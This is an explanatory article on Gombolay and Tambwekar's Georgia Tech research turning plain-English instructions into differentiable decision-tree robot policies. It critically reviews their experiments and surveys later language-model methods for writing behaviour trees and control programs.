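# Matthew Gombolay and Pradyumna Tambwekar on specifying robot policies in natural language

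## What problem were they trying to solve, and what is a differentiable decision tree?

Matthew Gombolay and Pradyumna Tambwekar are researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence who worked together at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech). Gombolay is an associate professor there and received his doctorate in autonomous systems from MIT in 2017. Georgia Tech's page *Matthew Gombolay* lists human-robot interaction and explainable AI among his research areas. Tambwekar was his doctoral student. In his dissertation, *Human-Centered Specification and Explanation for Mixed-Initiative Interactions* (2024), Tambwekar argues that people should be able both to tell an AI system what they want and to find out what it intends to do. He wants this to work for people with no programming skill.

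Gombolay and Tambwekar's system turns a few sentences of ordinary English, for instance on how a taxi should choose between two pick-up points, into a decision tree. The tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in actions. Training then improves the tree, and the user can inspect the result. Andrew Silva and Nakul Gopalan, also at Georgia Tech, were co-authors.

The work exists in several versions with different contents. Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2021) first posted it that January as a preprint, now titled *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees*. A version from February 2022, *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (2022), also included an experiment with 231 participants on whether people understand the trained policy. The journal article by Tambwekar,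 Silva and colleagues (2023), published in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in June 2023, omits the experiment, which has its own chapter in the dissertation.

### Instructions that people can read and training can improve

A policy is a rule for choosing an agent's action in each situation. One test case in this work is a simulated three-lane highway, where the situation consists of the positions and velocities of the four nearest cars. A simple policy might be to move left if the car ahead is close and the left lane is free, and otherwise to stay in lane. Formally, a policy assigns a probability to every available action in every situation.

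Reinforcement learning finds a good policy by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that earned more. On the simulated highway, the agent earns reward for driving fast and safely and loses it for crashing. The algorithm optimises for total reward over the whole drive, counting later rewards somewhat less than immediate ones. Without help, training starts from random behaviour, so the simulated car swerves and crashes for a while before it learns anything useful. A warm start shortens that phase by starting training from a sensible policy that someone supplies, such as the lane-changing rule above. Tambwekar and colleagues expect people to give decent but suboptimal instructions, which is why they want training to follow.

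Researchers had long been turning language into robot behaviour, and Tambwekar and colleagues divide the earlier systems into symbolic and neural ones. A symbolic system translates a sentence into a logical formula for a planning program, so that "move to the left" becomes move(a) ∧ dir(a, left). The formula is built from predicates, which are tests and actions that the designers define in advance. A person can read such a formula, but it contains nothing that reinforcement learning can adjust. Neural systems map words more or less directly to actions through a large number of adjustable weights. Training can improve them, but nobody can tell from the weights what the robot will do. The division is a little too neat, since some of the symbolic systems already used deep learning for the translation. Those systems still needed experts to write the predicates, and so does the one that Tambwekar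 and colleagues built.

Gombolay's group already had a method that combined the two properties, but people had to build the tree themselves. Silva and Gombolay, in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, called it a ProLoNet, short for propositional logic net. The user builds a decision tree from a menu of checks and actions, and the program copies the tree into a neural network of the same shape. Silva and Gombolay tested it with 15 people, who wrote policies for two drones tracking two wildfires, using checks such as "If Fire 1 is to my west". Reward was the negative distance between drones and fires, so numbers nearer zero are better. Before training, the participants' policies had a median reward of −23, compared with −87 for randomly initialised networks. After training, the medians were −7.9 and −52.

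The advantage was larger in a harder task, the full strategy game StarCraft II. The ProLoNet, starting from a tree that one of the authors wrote, won every game against the built-in opponent at its two easiest settings and 26% at "hard". No competing agent won a game at the easiest setting after 5,000 episodes of training, although two of them had the same advice in another form.

Silva and Gombolay tested how much mistakes in the advice hurt performance, which matters for the later work because a machine that translates prose into trees will make mistakes. They randomly reversed the sign of a share of the starting tree's numbers. In a small StarCraft battle, the correct tree scored 8.9, the altered trees scored between 4.1 and 5.9, and a random start scored −1.3, so flawed advice was still much better than none. In a lunar-landing game, the altered trees scored 45 to 50 and the random start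 scored 55, with wide error margins, so flawed advice didn't help.

The wildfire participants were mostly computer science students in their twenties, not the general public that Gombolay's group had in mind. Building a tree by hand also means specifying every rule in it, which Tambwekar and colleagues thought might demand a lot of mental effort from users in complicated settings. They chose written instructions instead, citing older research in which novices struggled with complex interfaces and users were more satisfied with natural language. They concede that they assumed people would rather write than build a tree, and they left the comparison to future work.

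### How the tree works

An ordinary decision tree cannot learn by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks through many small adjustments. The answer to a question such as "is the gap longer than 20 metres?" flips at a single point. Moving that threshold slightly changes nothing in most situations, which provides no basis for raising or lowering it.

A differentiable decision tree (DDT), an idea that Alberto Suárez and James Lutsko introduced in 1999, replaces the abrupt answer with a gradual one. Each node computes

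σ[a(p·x − c)], where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the list of numbers, called features, that describes the situation. The node has one weight in p for each feature, p·x is the weighted sum, and c is the threshold. The sigmoid function σ squeezes the result into a value between 0 and 1, which works as the degree to which the answer is yes. The factor a sets the steepness. When a is zero, every node gives 0.5, and as a grows, the outputs approach 0 or 1.

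Silva and Gombolay give an example of turning a verbal rule into such a node. The task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, and the person advises moving left if the cart is right of centre and moving right otherwise. Position is the first of four features, so p = [1, 0, 0, 0], and the centre is at zero, so c = 0. With the cart 2 units to the right and a = 1, the node outputs σ(2), about 0.88, and the agent moves left with that probability. The agent therefore usually follows the advice but sometimes tries the alternative, which is necessary for training.

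Each leaf at the bottom of the tree holds a probability for every action. A leaf's weight is the product of the values along the path to it, where a "yes" branch contributes the node's output and a "no" branch contributes one minus that output. The tree's output is the weighted sum of the action probabilities across all leaves.

In the appendix of their 2022 preprint, Tambwekar and colleagues work through a tree with three nodes, four leaves and two actions, called A and B here. The input is x = [0.1, 0.4, 2, −0.3] and a = 1.

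| Node | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (top) | σ(x₃ − 3) = σ(2 − 3) | 0.27 |
| 2 (after "yes" at node 1) | σ(0.6·x₂ + 0.5·x₄ − 0) = σ(0.24 − 0.15) | 0.52 |
| 3 (after "no" at node 1) | σ(x₁ + 0.5·x₂ − 1) = σ(0.1 + 0.2 − 1) | 0.33 |

Leaf 1, reached by two yeses, stands for action B and has weight 0.27 × 0.52 ≈ 0.14. Leaf 2 stands for action A and has weight 0.27 × 0.48 ≈ 0.13. On the other side of the tree, leaf 3 (action B) has weight 0.73 × 0.33 ≈ 0.24 and leaf 4 (action A) has weight 0.73 × 0.67 ≈ 0.49. Adding the weights for each action gives A a probability of about 0.62 and B about 0.38.

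All of these numbers vary smoothly with the weights and thresholds, so a learning algorithm can adjust the whole tree at once. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two main families of algorithm on a small problem with four states, where the best threshold was 2.5. Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will bring, could settle at five different thresholds, only one of which was right. Policy-gradient learning, which adjusts the action probabilities directly, could settle only at about 2.465. One small problem is weak evidence for a general rule, but the later language system also uses a policy-gradient method, proximal policy optimisation.

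### Turning the trained tree back into a readable one

After training, a DDT has the shape of a flowchart but can't be read as one, because a node may mix every feature and every leaf contributes to every decision. Discretisation turns it into an ordinary tree. In each node, the procedure keeps only the feature with the largest weight and divides the threshold by that weight, so that the comparison works on the raw feature. It then makes the node's steepness infinite, so the result is either yes or no. Each leaf keeps only its most probable action.

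In the example, node 1 becomes "x₃ > 3". Node 2 has weights of 0.6 on x₂ and 0.5 on x₄, so it keeps only x₂ and becomes "x₂ > 0". Node 3 becomes "x₁ > 1". The input above has x₃ = 2 and x₁ = 0.1, so it fails the test at node 1 and then the test at node 3. The path ends at leaf 4 with action A, which the soft tree also favoured.

The two trees do not always agree. With x₄ changed to −0.6, the trained test at node 2 comes to 0.24 − 0.30 = −0.06, which leans towards no, while the discretised test still gives yes because x₂ is 0.4. Raising x₃ to 5 as well makes the path run through node 2. The soft tree then gives action A a probability of about 0.53, while the discretised tree returns B. If x₂ stood for the room in the next lane and x₄ for how fast a car there was closing in, the trained policy would use both, while the discretised one would use only the room.

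Turning each node's answer into a strict yes or no can also change the action, even if no feature drops out. Suppose the three nodes give 0.55, 0.55 and 0.1. The soft tree gives action A a probability of 0.65, mostly because of leaf 4, but the hard tree treats both 0.55s as yes, so it reaches leaf 1 and chooses action B.

In the 2022 preprint, Tambwekar and colleagues write that discretisation is possible without sacrificing performance, and cite Silva and colleagues for it. The cited results support this for only one of four tasks, cart-and-pole balancing, where average reward went from 500 to 499.5. Reward fell from −32.0 to −36.4 in wildfire tracking and from 6.6 to 4.2 in the small StarCraft battle. It fell much further in lunar landing, from 97.9 to −88. The discretised trees still beat ordinary trees that Silva and colleagues fitted afterwards to the best agent's decisions on all four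 tasks, so the method had real value. But a designer has to choose between running the soft tree, which differs from the tree the user inspects, and running the discretised tree, which may perform worse than training suggested.

Paleja, Niu and colleagues, from the same laboratory, later put this more bluntly in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Continuous Control*. They call the discretised tree "inconsistent with the original DDT" and propose a replacement, Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs). Versions of that work go back to *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022). Their tasks need continuous outputs, such as a steering angle. The table gives average reward for a soft tree, a soft tree discretised after training, and the simplest kind of ICCT, which has a fixed output at each leaf.

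| Task | Soft tree | Discretised after training | ICCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 5 | 984 |
| Lunar lander | 226 | −452 | 192 |
| Lane keeping | 465 | −43,526 | 374 |
| Single-lane ring road | 121 | 68 | 121 |
| Multi-lane ring road | 1,248 | 665 | 1,272 |
| Figure-of-eight road | 1,033 | 323 | 1,004 |

The comparison favours the ICCT on the first two tasks, where it had 32 leaves and the discretised trees had 2 and 8. On the four driving tasks both had 16 leaves, and the ICCT still did better. Discretisation probably hurts performance more here than it would for the taxi and highway policies of Tambwekar and colleagues, which choose among a few distinct actions, because it removes a soft tree's ability to blend its leaves into intermediate steering angles.

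ICCTs avoid the problem by discretising during training instead of after it. To compute an action, the tree uses one feature per node and a hard yes or no. To work out how to adjust the weights, the algorithm uses a smooth version of the same choice, since the hard one provides no gradient. The policy that earns the reward is therefore the one a person can read. More elaborate ICCTs put a short formula at each leaf. In one lunar-landing tree, for example, a leaf sets the main engine to 2.1 times the lander's angle plus 0.2. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), another paper on ICCTs, cautions that very deep trees are hard for people to understand or to trace by hand.

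## How does a written description become a trained policy, and how well did it work?

Tambwekar and colleagues tested their system on simulations of the three-lane highway described above and of a taxi that serves an airport, a village and a city. Passengers are always available in the city, but there may be traffic on the way. The road to the village is always clear, but the taxi may have to wait there for a passenger. The policy receives the taxi's location, the traffic towards the city and the waiting time at the village, then chooses whether to drive somewhere or wait.

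### One instruction from start to finish

Suppose a user writes: "Check the traffic first. If the road to the city is clear, go there. If it is jammed, go to the village, unless the wait there is long, in which case go to the city anyway." (This example is invented. The real taxi instructions averaged 81 words.)

A neural network called HAN2Tree converts the text into a lexical decision tree, in which each node is one of 20 predicates that the designers fixed in advance. Here the first node tests whether there is traffic towards the city. If there isn't, the taxi drives to the city. If there is, a second node tests whether the wait at the village is long, and the taxi drives to the city if it is and to the village if it isn't. After seeing the tree, the user can correct it or rewrite the description before training starts.

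The program then copies the tree into a DDT, using a table that gives each predicate its weights and threshold. If the designers had defined traffic as a delay of more than 30 minutes, the traffic node would get a weight of 1 on the traffic feature, 0 on everything else and a threshold of 30. A user who would call a ten-minute delay "traffic" can't express that unless the list of predicates includes a suitable one.

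The starting policy follows the instruction only loosely because its tests are soft. With a delay of 40 minutes, a wait of 10 minutes and a steepness of 0.1, the two nodes output 0.73 and 0.27, so the taxi goes to the village, as the user asked, with a probability of only 0.53.

Proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method that limits how far the policy can change in one update, now trains the DDT over many trips. Suppose the first threshold ends up at 45 minutes. After discretisation, the first question in the readable tree is whether the delay exceeds 45 minutes, so the user can see that the trained taxi will drive into traffic they had told it to avoid.

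### How HAN2Tree works

The first half of HAN2Tree is a hierarchical attention network, a design for long texts that processes words first and sentences second. A recurrent neural network goes through each sentence one word at a time and produces a list of numbers, h, for each word, which also reflects the words before it. An attention step then determines how much each word counts. For word t in sentence i, the weight α and the resulting summary s of the sentence are

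α_it = exp(h_it · W) / Σ_j exp(h_ij · W),  s_i = Σ_t α_it h_it,

where W is a list of weights that the network learns in training. If the products h · W for a three-word sentence were 2, 1 and 0, the words would get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network repeats the procedure one level up, with sentences in place of words, and ends with a single list of numbers, H, for the whole description. The idea is that an aside about how much the writer likes taxis should get little weight, and a sentence about traffic should get a lot.

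The second half, the decoder, builds the tree from the top. It starts from H and predicts a predicate. If the predicate is a test, the decoder opens two branches, one for "yes" and one for "no", and continues each from its state at that test. At every step it recalculates how much attention to give each sentence, so the branch for heavy traffic can use the sentence about the village. It stops when every branch ends or the tree reaches its maximum depth. Tambwekar and colleagues adapted the decoder from Seq2Tree, a model that Li Dong and Mirella Lapata published in 2016 for turning short questions into logical formulas.

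### Where the training examples came from

No existing dataset paired descriptions of whole policies with decision trees, so Tambwekar and colleagues collected one on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They paid up to $2.50 per response, according to the 2022 preprint. Participants saw pictures and a written account of the taxi or the highway but never operated the simulation. Each person dragged predicates into a blank tree with 15 fields on four levels, enough for seven tests and eight actions, though shallower trees were allowed. After building the tree, they described it in their own words.

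The researchers checked every response against a rubric. They kept a description only if it mentioned most of the decisions in the tree, and they threw out text that participants had copied from elsewhere or that was unrelated to the policy. This left 400 pairs of tree and text, 200 for each simulation. They also made small corrections to the language.

That is very little data for training a neural network, so they generated variants of the descriptions. They replaced words with synonyms and used back-translation, in which a machine translator puts a description into another language and back into English. This changes the wording but mostly keeps the meaning. They ended up with 978 taxi examples and 998 highway examples, with descriptions averaging 81 and 92 words. Descriptions in comparable datasets, which contain single questions or commands, average 7 to 11 words.

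The order of the two tasks matters because someone who has just filled in a tree will tend to describe it from the top down, one branch at a time, in words close to those of the predicates. A taxi owner who has never seen a tree might start with an exception, leave a case out or contradict themselves. Tambwekar and colleagues chose this order to get descriptions relevant to the trees. They acknowledge that their approach may do worse on instructions "in the wild", but say its building blocks will still be useful for models that can handle such instructions. The rubric also made the test easier, since it removed descriptions that didn't match their trees.

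The participants may also have been more experienced than the label "novice" suggests. Tambwekar and colleagues collected no demographic information, so nobody knows how many participants could program. They also did not test the assumption that people would rather write a description than build a tree, though they could have, because every participant did both.

They have better support for limiting the trees to four levels, because in pilot studies four levels were enough for most of the behaviour possible in these two simulations. A task that needed deeper trees would require a different interface for collecting data, but they think the same method would apply.

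### How accurate was the translation?

Tambwekar and colleagues compared HAN2Tree with three other models. Seq2Seq writes the tree as one flat sequence. Seq2Tree has the branching decoder but processes the description as a single stream of words instead of sentence by sentence. The third model is Seq2Tree with added word representations from BERT, a language model Google had already trained on a large body of text.

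All four went through five-fold cross-validation, which divides the examples into five parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the rest. A tree counts as correct only if it matches the participant's tree exactly. The table gives the average percentage of correct trees and of correct individual predicates, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model | Taxi, whole trees | Highway, whole trees | Taxi, predicates | Highway, predicates |
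|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAN2Tree | 86.30 (0.55) | 80.38 (0.48) | 95.23 (0.12) | 92.83 (0.36) |
| Seq2Tree | 86.04 (0.64) | 80.11 (0.27) | 94.83 (0.23) | 91.58 (0.23) |
| Seq2Tree with BERT | 81.84 (1.26) | 77.17 (0.65) | 93.07 (0.50) | 90.38 (0.67) |
| Seq2Seq | 76.54 (0.33) | 65.11 (0.96) | 90.35 (0.11) | 88.12 (0.11) |

The branching decoder clearly helped, by about 10 percentage points in the taxi task and 15 on the highway. The sentence-by-sentence encoder, which distinguishes HAN2Tree from Seq2Tree, made almost no difference to whole trees. HAN2Tree's lead of 0.26 and 0.27 points is smaller than the standard deviations and amounts to two or three trees out of nearly a thousand. Tambwekar and colleagues concede that the two models perform comparably. They still prefer HAN2Tree because it should cope better with long descriptions, perhaps of about 1,000 words. That may be true, but they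 couldn't test it on descriptions that averaged 81 and 92 words.

Adding BERT made the results worse. Tambwekar and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset, and suggest that with so few examples it was easier to learn this narrow task from scratch than to adapt what BERT had learned elsewhere. They expected BERT to do relatively better with more data. They tested BERT only as an extra input to Seq2Tree and did not use the full model as the encoder, so the result is weak evidence about pretrained language models in general.

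A more serious problem may affect all four models. Tambwekar and colleagues split the data into training and validation sets after generating the variants, and they do not mention keeping variants of the same description together. Each original had nearly five versions on average. If the five-fold split was random too, well over 99% of the test descriptions had at least one other version in the training data, with the same tree as the right answer. This is an inference from the procedure they describe, and they may have guarded against it. If they didn't, a model could score well partly by matching a test description to a reworded version in its training data, and accuracy on a new person's description would be lower than the table suggests. This would probably affect the ranking of the models less than the percentages.

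The percentages changed a lot between versions. For the highway, Tambwekar and colleagues reported 97% in January 2021 and 80% in the final article. The descriptions contained 717 different words in the first version and 1,162 in the last, so the later test was probably harder.

Exact matching is strict in that it counts a tree as wrong even if it produces the same behaviour as the right one. But a user skimming a tree could easily miss an error that makes sense. In one example, HAN2Tree replaced the action "drive to the city" with a small subtree that checked the waiting time first. The result was not the policy the person had described, but Tambwekar and colleagues remark that it was still a sensible one.

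### Did the language help the training?

The next experiment compared DDTs that started from translated descriptions with DDTs that started from random numbers and with an ordinary three-layer neural network. The measure was the average reward over a moving window of 100 episodes, each a complete run of the simulation. "Initial" is the first such average and "best" is the highest during training. The figures are medians with standard errors, and higher is better.

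| Starting point | Taxi, initial | Taxi, best | Highway, initial | Highway, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDT from language | 4.04 ± 0.32 | 8.79 ± 0.17 | −1.28 ± 0.27 | 10.00 ± 0.41 |
| Random DDT | 3.45 ± 0.28 | 8.26 ± 0.12 | −1.49 ± 0.18 | 9.81 ± 0.43 |
| Neural network | 0.80 ± 0.43 | 8.22 ± 0.04 | −3.79 ± 0.03 | −0.36 ± 0.30 |

The language-initialised DDTs scored highest in every column, but on the highway their lead over random DDTs was well within the errors. Most of the improvement there came from using a tree. Replacing a neural network with a random DDT raised the best reward by 10.17, and initialising the tree from language added another 0.19. In the taxi task, language made a larger difference, about half a point at both stages.

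Even that difference is doubtful, because Tambwekar and colleagues translated 10 to 15 descriptions for the comparison and reported the average of only the best five. They describe no such selection for the random DDTs. If results follow a bell curve, taking the best 5 out of 10 raises the average by about three quarters of a standard deviation, and the best 5 out of 15 by about one. An increase that large could account for much of the taxi lead. The reported averages also overstate what a user can expect, since a user has one description and can't choose the best of several.

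The January 2021 preprint contains a fairer test, in which Tambwekar and colleagues averaged the results from ten randomly chosen descriptions. In the taxi task, the median best reward was 7.2 for language-initialised trees, 6.6 for random ones and 1.6 for the neural network, and the language-initialised trees' advantage over both was statistically significant. They also had significant advantages in the highway task. However, the neural network's best taxi reward rose from 1.6 in that version to 8.2 in the final one, so the training set-up must have changed considerably, and the early comparison may have overstated the trees' advantage. The evidence supports the more modest claim in the final article's abstract that policies initialised by a person "can match" the alternatives.

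This is a much weaker effect than Silva and Gombolay found when people built trees by hand for the wildfire drones. Tambwekar and colleagues suspect translation errors, since the head start was smaller on the highway, where the translations were less accurate. Two tasks are too few to confirm this, and it may also be harder to give good advice about overtaking from a picture of a road than to say when a taxi should avoid traffic. Training DDTs from the participants' own trees as well as from the translated ones would have separated bad translation from bad advice, but the published comparison didn't include this. The measure also doesn't isolate how well the policies performed before training, because the first 100 episodes include some training.

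Researchers still train policies from language first and then from reward. In *The Blindfolded Controller* (2026), for example, a model makes the first decisions from a plain-language description of the environment and the task, a policy learns to imitate those decisions, and reinforcement learning then improves the policy.

Tambwekar and colleagues also put a taxi policy on a physical robot. They used the Robotarium, a set of small robots that researchers can control remotely, and the robot carried its imaginary passenger to the airport as instructed. They showed one working example and reported no success rate. The task was also simplified, because the platform always gives the program the location of everything and the policy only had to choose between waiting and going to one of a few destinations. The demonstration appears in the preprints but not in the final article.

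### What if the reward and the instruction disagree?

The user's description sets the initial policy, which training then changes to earn more reward. The reward doesn't depend on the description, and participants had no say in it, although Tambwekar and colleagues call it "user-defined". On the highway, for example, speed earns reward. If someone wrote "stay in the right-hand lane and never overtake", the car would drive cautiously at first, but training would then favour overtaking wherever that increased the reward, because there is no penalty for departing from the description.

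Up to a point, the designers want this. In an early paper on the ProLoNet, *Neural-encoding Human Experts' Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Silva and Gombolay present the network's capacity for "outgrowing its original specification" as an advantage. If the person was mistaken about the best time to change lanes, the change is an improvement. But people also have preferences that the reward leaves out, such as a smooth ride for a nervous passenger, and training can override those just as it corrects mistakes. Only the person can tell which kind of change has taken place, and to do so they need to read the trained tree and compare it with what they wrote.

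The experiments did not include this step. The people who wrote the descriptions never saw the trained policies, and Tambwekar and colleagues report no rewards for discretised versions of the language-initialised trees. Silva and colleagues had earlier shown that a discretised tree can behave quite differently from the soft one.

Reading the policy also leaves the reward unexamined. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, point out that a policy tree shows what triggers an action but not the underlying reason for it. They used DDTs for the reward instead. Their method learns from comparisons in which a person says which of two stretches of behaviour is better. The tree assigns a reward to each moment, and if the totals for the two stretches are R₁ and R₂, the model gives the second a probability of exp(R₂) /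 (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) of being preferred. Training adjusts the tree until these probabilities fit the comparisons.

Their clearest case is the cart-and-pole task. The true aim was to keep the pole within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre of the track, but in the training examples the pole nearly always fell long before the cart got that far. The learned tree's three tests depended mostly on the pole's angle and set no clear limit on the cart's position. Anyone reading the tree could see that before training a policy on it. The problem didn't show in the policy's score from the usual starting positions, which was a perfect 200. When the cart started near the edge of the allowed range, the policy scored about 8, compared with 172 for one trained on the true reward. A neural network trained on the same comparisons had the same fault, but it could be seen only after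 reinforcement learning.

The method also revealed an error in the reward for Beam Rider, an Atari game about shooting enemy ships. The screen flashes yellow both when the player destroys a ship and when the player loses a life, and the tree gave no reward for states with the flash. Agents trained on this reward moved to one side of the screen and never fired.

The approach became less practical as the tasks grew harder. On the two Atari games Kalra and Brown tried, Beam Rider and Breakout, the trees did not match a neural-network reward when results were averaged without the highest and lowest quarters. The trees' best averages came from soft trees, whose rewards can't be traced to a few decisions. Kalra and Brown also found deeper trees harder to interpret. A taxi owner who wanted a readable reward as well as a readable policy would have to judge many pairs of trips, which is much more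 work than writing a paragraph.

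## Can general language models now do the translating?

Tambwekar and Gombolay also tried to infer a user's goals from a single paragraph. In *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language*, Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (2023) had people describe their plans for the board game Risk in prose. They trained a model to infer each player's goals from the text, then compared it with human readers and ChatGPT.

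### Goals and constraints in place of a policy

In Risk, players place troops on a map and fight for territory. The model outputs a rating for each of six goals, such as "maximize battles", from −100 (harmful to the plan) to 100 (essential). It also outputs up to eight of 190 possible constraints, such as "I must have troops on Blue", where Blue is a continent. This output doesn't determine a move, so a separate program would have to find moves that serve the goals within the constraints.

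Unlike the taxi descriptions, which training can override, constraints could stay in force throughout training. Tambwekar and colleagues built a Risk simulator for this purpose but did not train an agent in it, so they tested only the translation.

They collected 1,053 examples from 230 people on Mechanical Turk and Prolific, a similar marketplace. Each participant saw a map on which two opponents had already placed their troops. The participant then placed 14 troops, filled in the goals and constraints, and described the strategy. The descriptions averaged 99 words. As in the taxi study, participants wrote after filling in the structured answer, which the researchers acknowledge may have pushed participants towards its vocabulary.

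They used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with 125 million adjustable weights, as the translator and trained it further on these examples. It predicted which of five equal bands each rating fell into rather than the exact rating. To make up for the small dataset, they first trained it on 4,000 artificial strategies made from sentence templates. This and two other changes raised its accuracy on constraints from 63% to 68%.

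They held back 30 examples for the final test. They gave 114 people a tutorial and one worked example, and asked each to interpret three strategies. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, received the same information in a prompt of about 1,000 words. The table gives the average number of correct answers, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Interpreter | Goals correct, out of 6 | Constraints correct, out of 8 |
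|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 2.76 (1.05) | 5.53 (1.26) |
| People | 1.87 (1.12) | 4.28 (1.83) |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 2.10 (1.27) | 3.80 (1.51) |

RoBERTa's lead was statistically significant in both columns, but it got fewer than half the goals right. Random guessing among five bands would get 1.2 right. The constraint scores are also slightly inflated, because an empty slot seems to count as correct if the player left one empty too, and players gave only 5.6 constraints on average.

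The low human scores suggest that the text often didn't contain the answer. One player's 50 may be another's 90, as the researchers point out, and a reader can't tell which scale the writer was using. RoBERTa could learn how players tend to use the scale from about a thousand examples, while the people and ChatGPT had one. RoBERTa had probably also trained on other strategies by the same players, since most players contributed several and the 30 test examples were chosen at random. The result is therefore better evidence that examples help than that general language models are weak, and GPT-3.5 is also several generations old. A current model would probably do much better on the constraints, which players mostly state outright, than on the ratings.

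### Language models that write behaviour trees

Most recent work on turning commands into readable robot policies uses behaviour trees, which are common in robotics software. Unlike a decision tree, a behaviour tree can handle sequences and failures. Its inner nodes contain instructions such as "do these steps in order" or "if this fails, try that", and its leaves are actions and checks. The program runs through the tree repeatedly, and each node returns success, failure or "still running" to the node above.

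A small specialised model could still beat the big general ones in early 2026. In *BTGenBot-2*, Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026) fine-tuned a model with one billion weights on 5,204 descriptions, each paired with a behaviour tree. They tested it and several general models on 52 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, each with a list of the robot's available actions. The table shows how many tasks each model completed with its first tree.

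| Model | No example in the prompt | One example | Hard tasks only, no example |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTGenBot-2 | 44 of 52 | 48 of 52 | 12 of 16 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 37 of 52 | 44 of 52 | 5 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 34 of 52 | 44 of 52 | 4 of 16 |

BTGenBot-2 reached 47 and 51 with a module that catches malformed trees and regenerates parts that fail during execution. The same module raised Claude Opus 4.1 to 40 and 46.

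This looks like the Risk result again, but the source of the examples differs in an important way. Izzo and colleagues began with 570 trees from real robotics projects, and a general model, GPT-4o-mini, produced the variants and wrote all the descriptions. Tambwekar and colleagues had needed crowdworkers for that. The general models also improved a lot with a single example, and both have since had several successors.

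Salfity, Anderson and Pryor (2026), in *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent*, used no task-specific training. Their language model first queries the robot's software for its available skills, allowed tree nodes, and known objects and places. The model then writes a behavior tree, and the robot's software checks that every leaf is a real skill with valid settings. If the check fails, the model receives the error message and can try again, up to five times.

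With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the robot completed 56 of 60 structured tasks in simulation and 45 of 50 tasks that varied the wording. Adding ready-made tree fragments for common patterns, such as searching several places in turn, raised these totals to 58 and 48. The fragments helped Gemma 4, a smaller model that can run on a local machine, much more, raising its total on the structured tasks from 30 to 50. On a real wheeled robot, Sonnet completed all 14 tasks without the fragments.

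The instructions were short, though, and far simpler than the taxi descriptions. A typical one was "Search pantry, then fridge for bread. If found, pick it up." Salfity and colleagues also report no trial with the non-expert operators they have in mind.

They also gave the system ten requests that the robot had no skills for. Sonnet refused seven, and Gemma refused five in simulation and seven on the real robot. In most of the other cases, the model wrote a valid tree for something similar. When asked to call the elevator, for example, it could send the robot there to wait. The automatic check passes such a tree because every step in it is possible. A person who read the tree before the robot ran it might notice the mismatch, but Salfity and colleagues left human review for future work.

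### Language models that write and revise programs

People can read and check these behaviour trees, but neither group improved them with a reward, which was one of the two purposes of the DDT. Other researchers use a language model to improve the policy as well as write it. The model writes the policy as a program, a simulator scores the program, and the model rewrites it.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, kept a pool of the 16 best programs. In each round, GPT-4o-mini received some of them, with their scores and pictures of how they had behaved, and wrote a new one with a short explanation. On lunar landing and a racing game where the program's only input is the screen image, the best programs after up to 2,000 requests performed comparably to neural networks trained by proximal policy optimisation. As with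 an ICCT, a person can read the same policy that was scored.

Writing code may also be easier for language models than running reinforcement learning themselves. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had models from several companies do both on three small control problems, including balancing a pendulum. Nearly all the models did worse when they trained a policy than when they wrote a controller in Python.

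The closest successor to the original design is a highway-driving system described in *ADRD* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which uses language models in three roles. A planner receives the traffic rules, a description of the road and a desired style, such as cautious or fast, and writes driving tactics in prose. A coder turns these into a decision tree in Python. After a crash in the simulator, a third role uses the recorded trajectories to determine whether the tactic or the code was at fault, and the cycle repeats. Zeng and colleagues report better driving than with conventional reinforcement learning. A person can also edit the prose tactics directly, which the taxi system allowed only before training.

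Crashes are a fairly crude signal, since a policy can be poor without crashing. *RL-LLM-DT* (2024) instead used reinforcement learning to find weaknesses, training a neural network to play against the tree. A language model then analyzed the tree's defeats and proposed a better tree.

Gradient descent changes the numbers in a DDT but not the shape of the tree, so a user can compare the trained tree with the original node by node. A language model, by contrast, can replace the whole program in one revision. Numerical training that works on ordinary trees would be useful, and *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one such method, which improves a tree with policy gradients without softening it first.

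No published study seems to compare DDTs with policies written by a language model. Hu and colleagues compared their programs with neural networks and with an earlier program-writing method. They left out approaches that fit a readable policy to a trained network, because these need a separate training stage that would have made the comparison uneven. It is therefore unknown whether a DDT or a language model's policy would do better on the taxi or highway task from the same description.

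### Checking a policy that nobody can read

A language model can also supply a network's weights, which the warm start set using a fixed table. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had two language models write every number in a small neural network from a task description and a formal model of the environment.

Simple arithmetic makes this possible. Let relu(z) be z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and suppose the taxi's delay x comes in whole minutes. Then

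relu(x − 30) − relu(x − 31)

is 1 if the delay exceeds 30 minutes and 0 if it doesn't. A delay of 40 gives 10 − 9 = 1, and a delay of 20 gives 0 − 0 = 0. Further neurons can combine such tests into rules. Unlike a DDT with soft nodes, a network built this way can follow the instruction exactly from the start.

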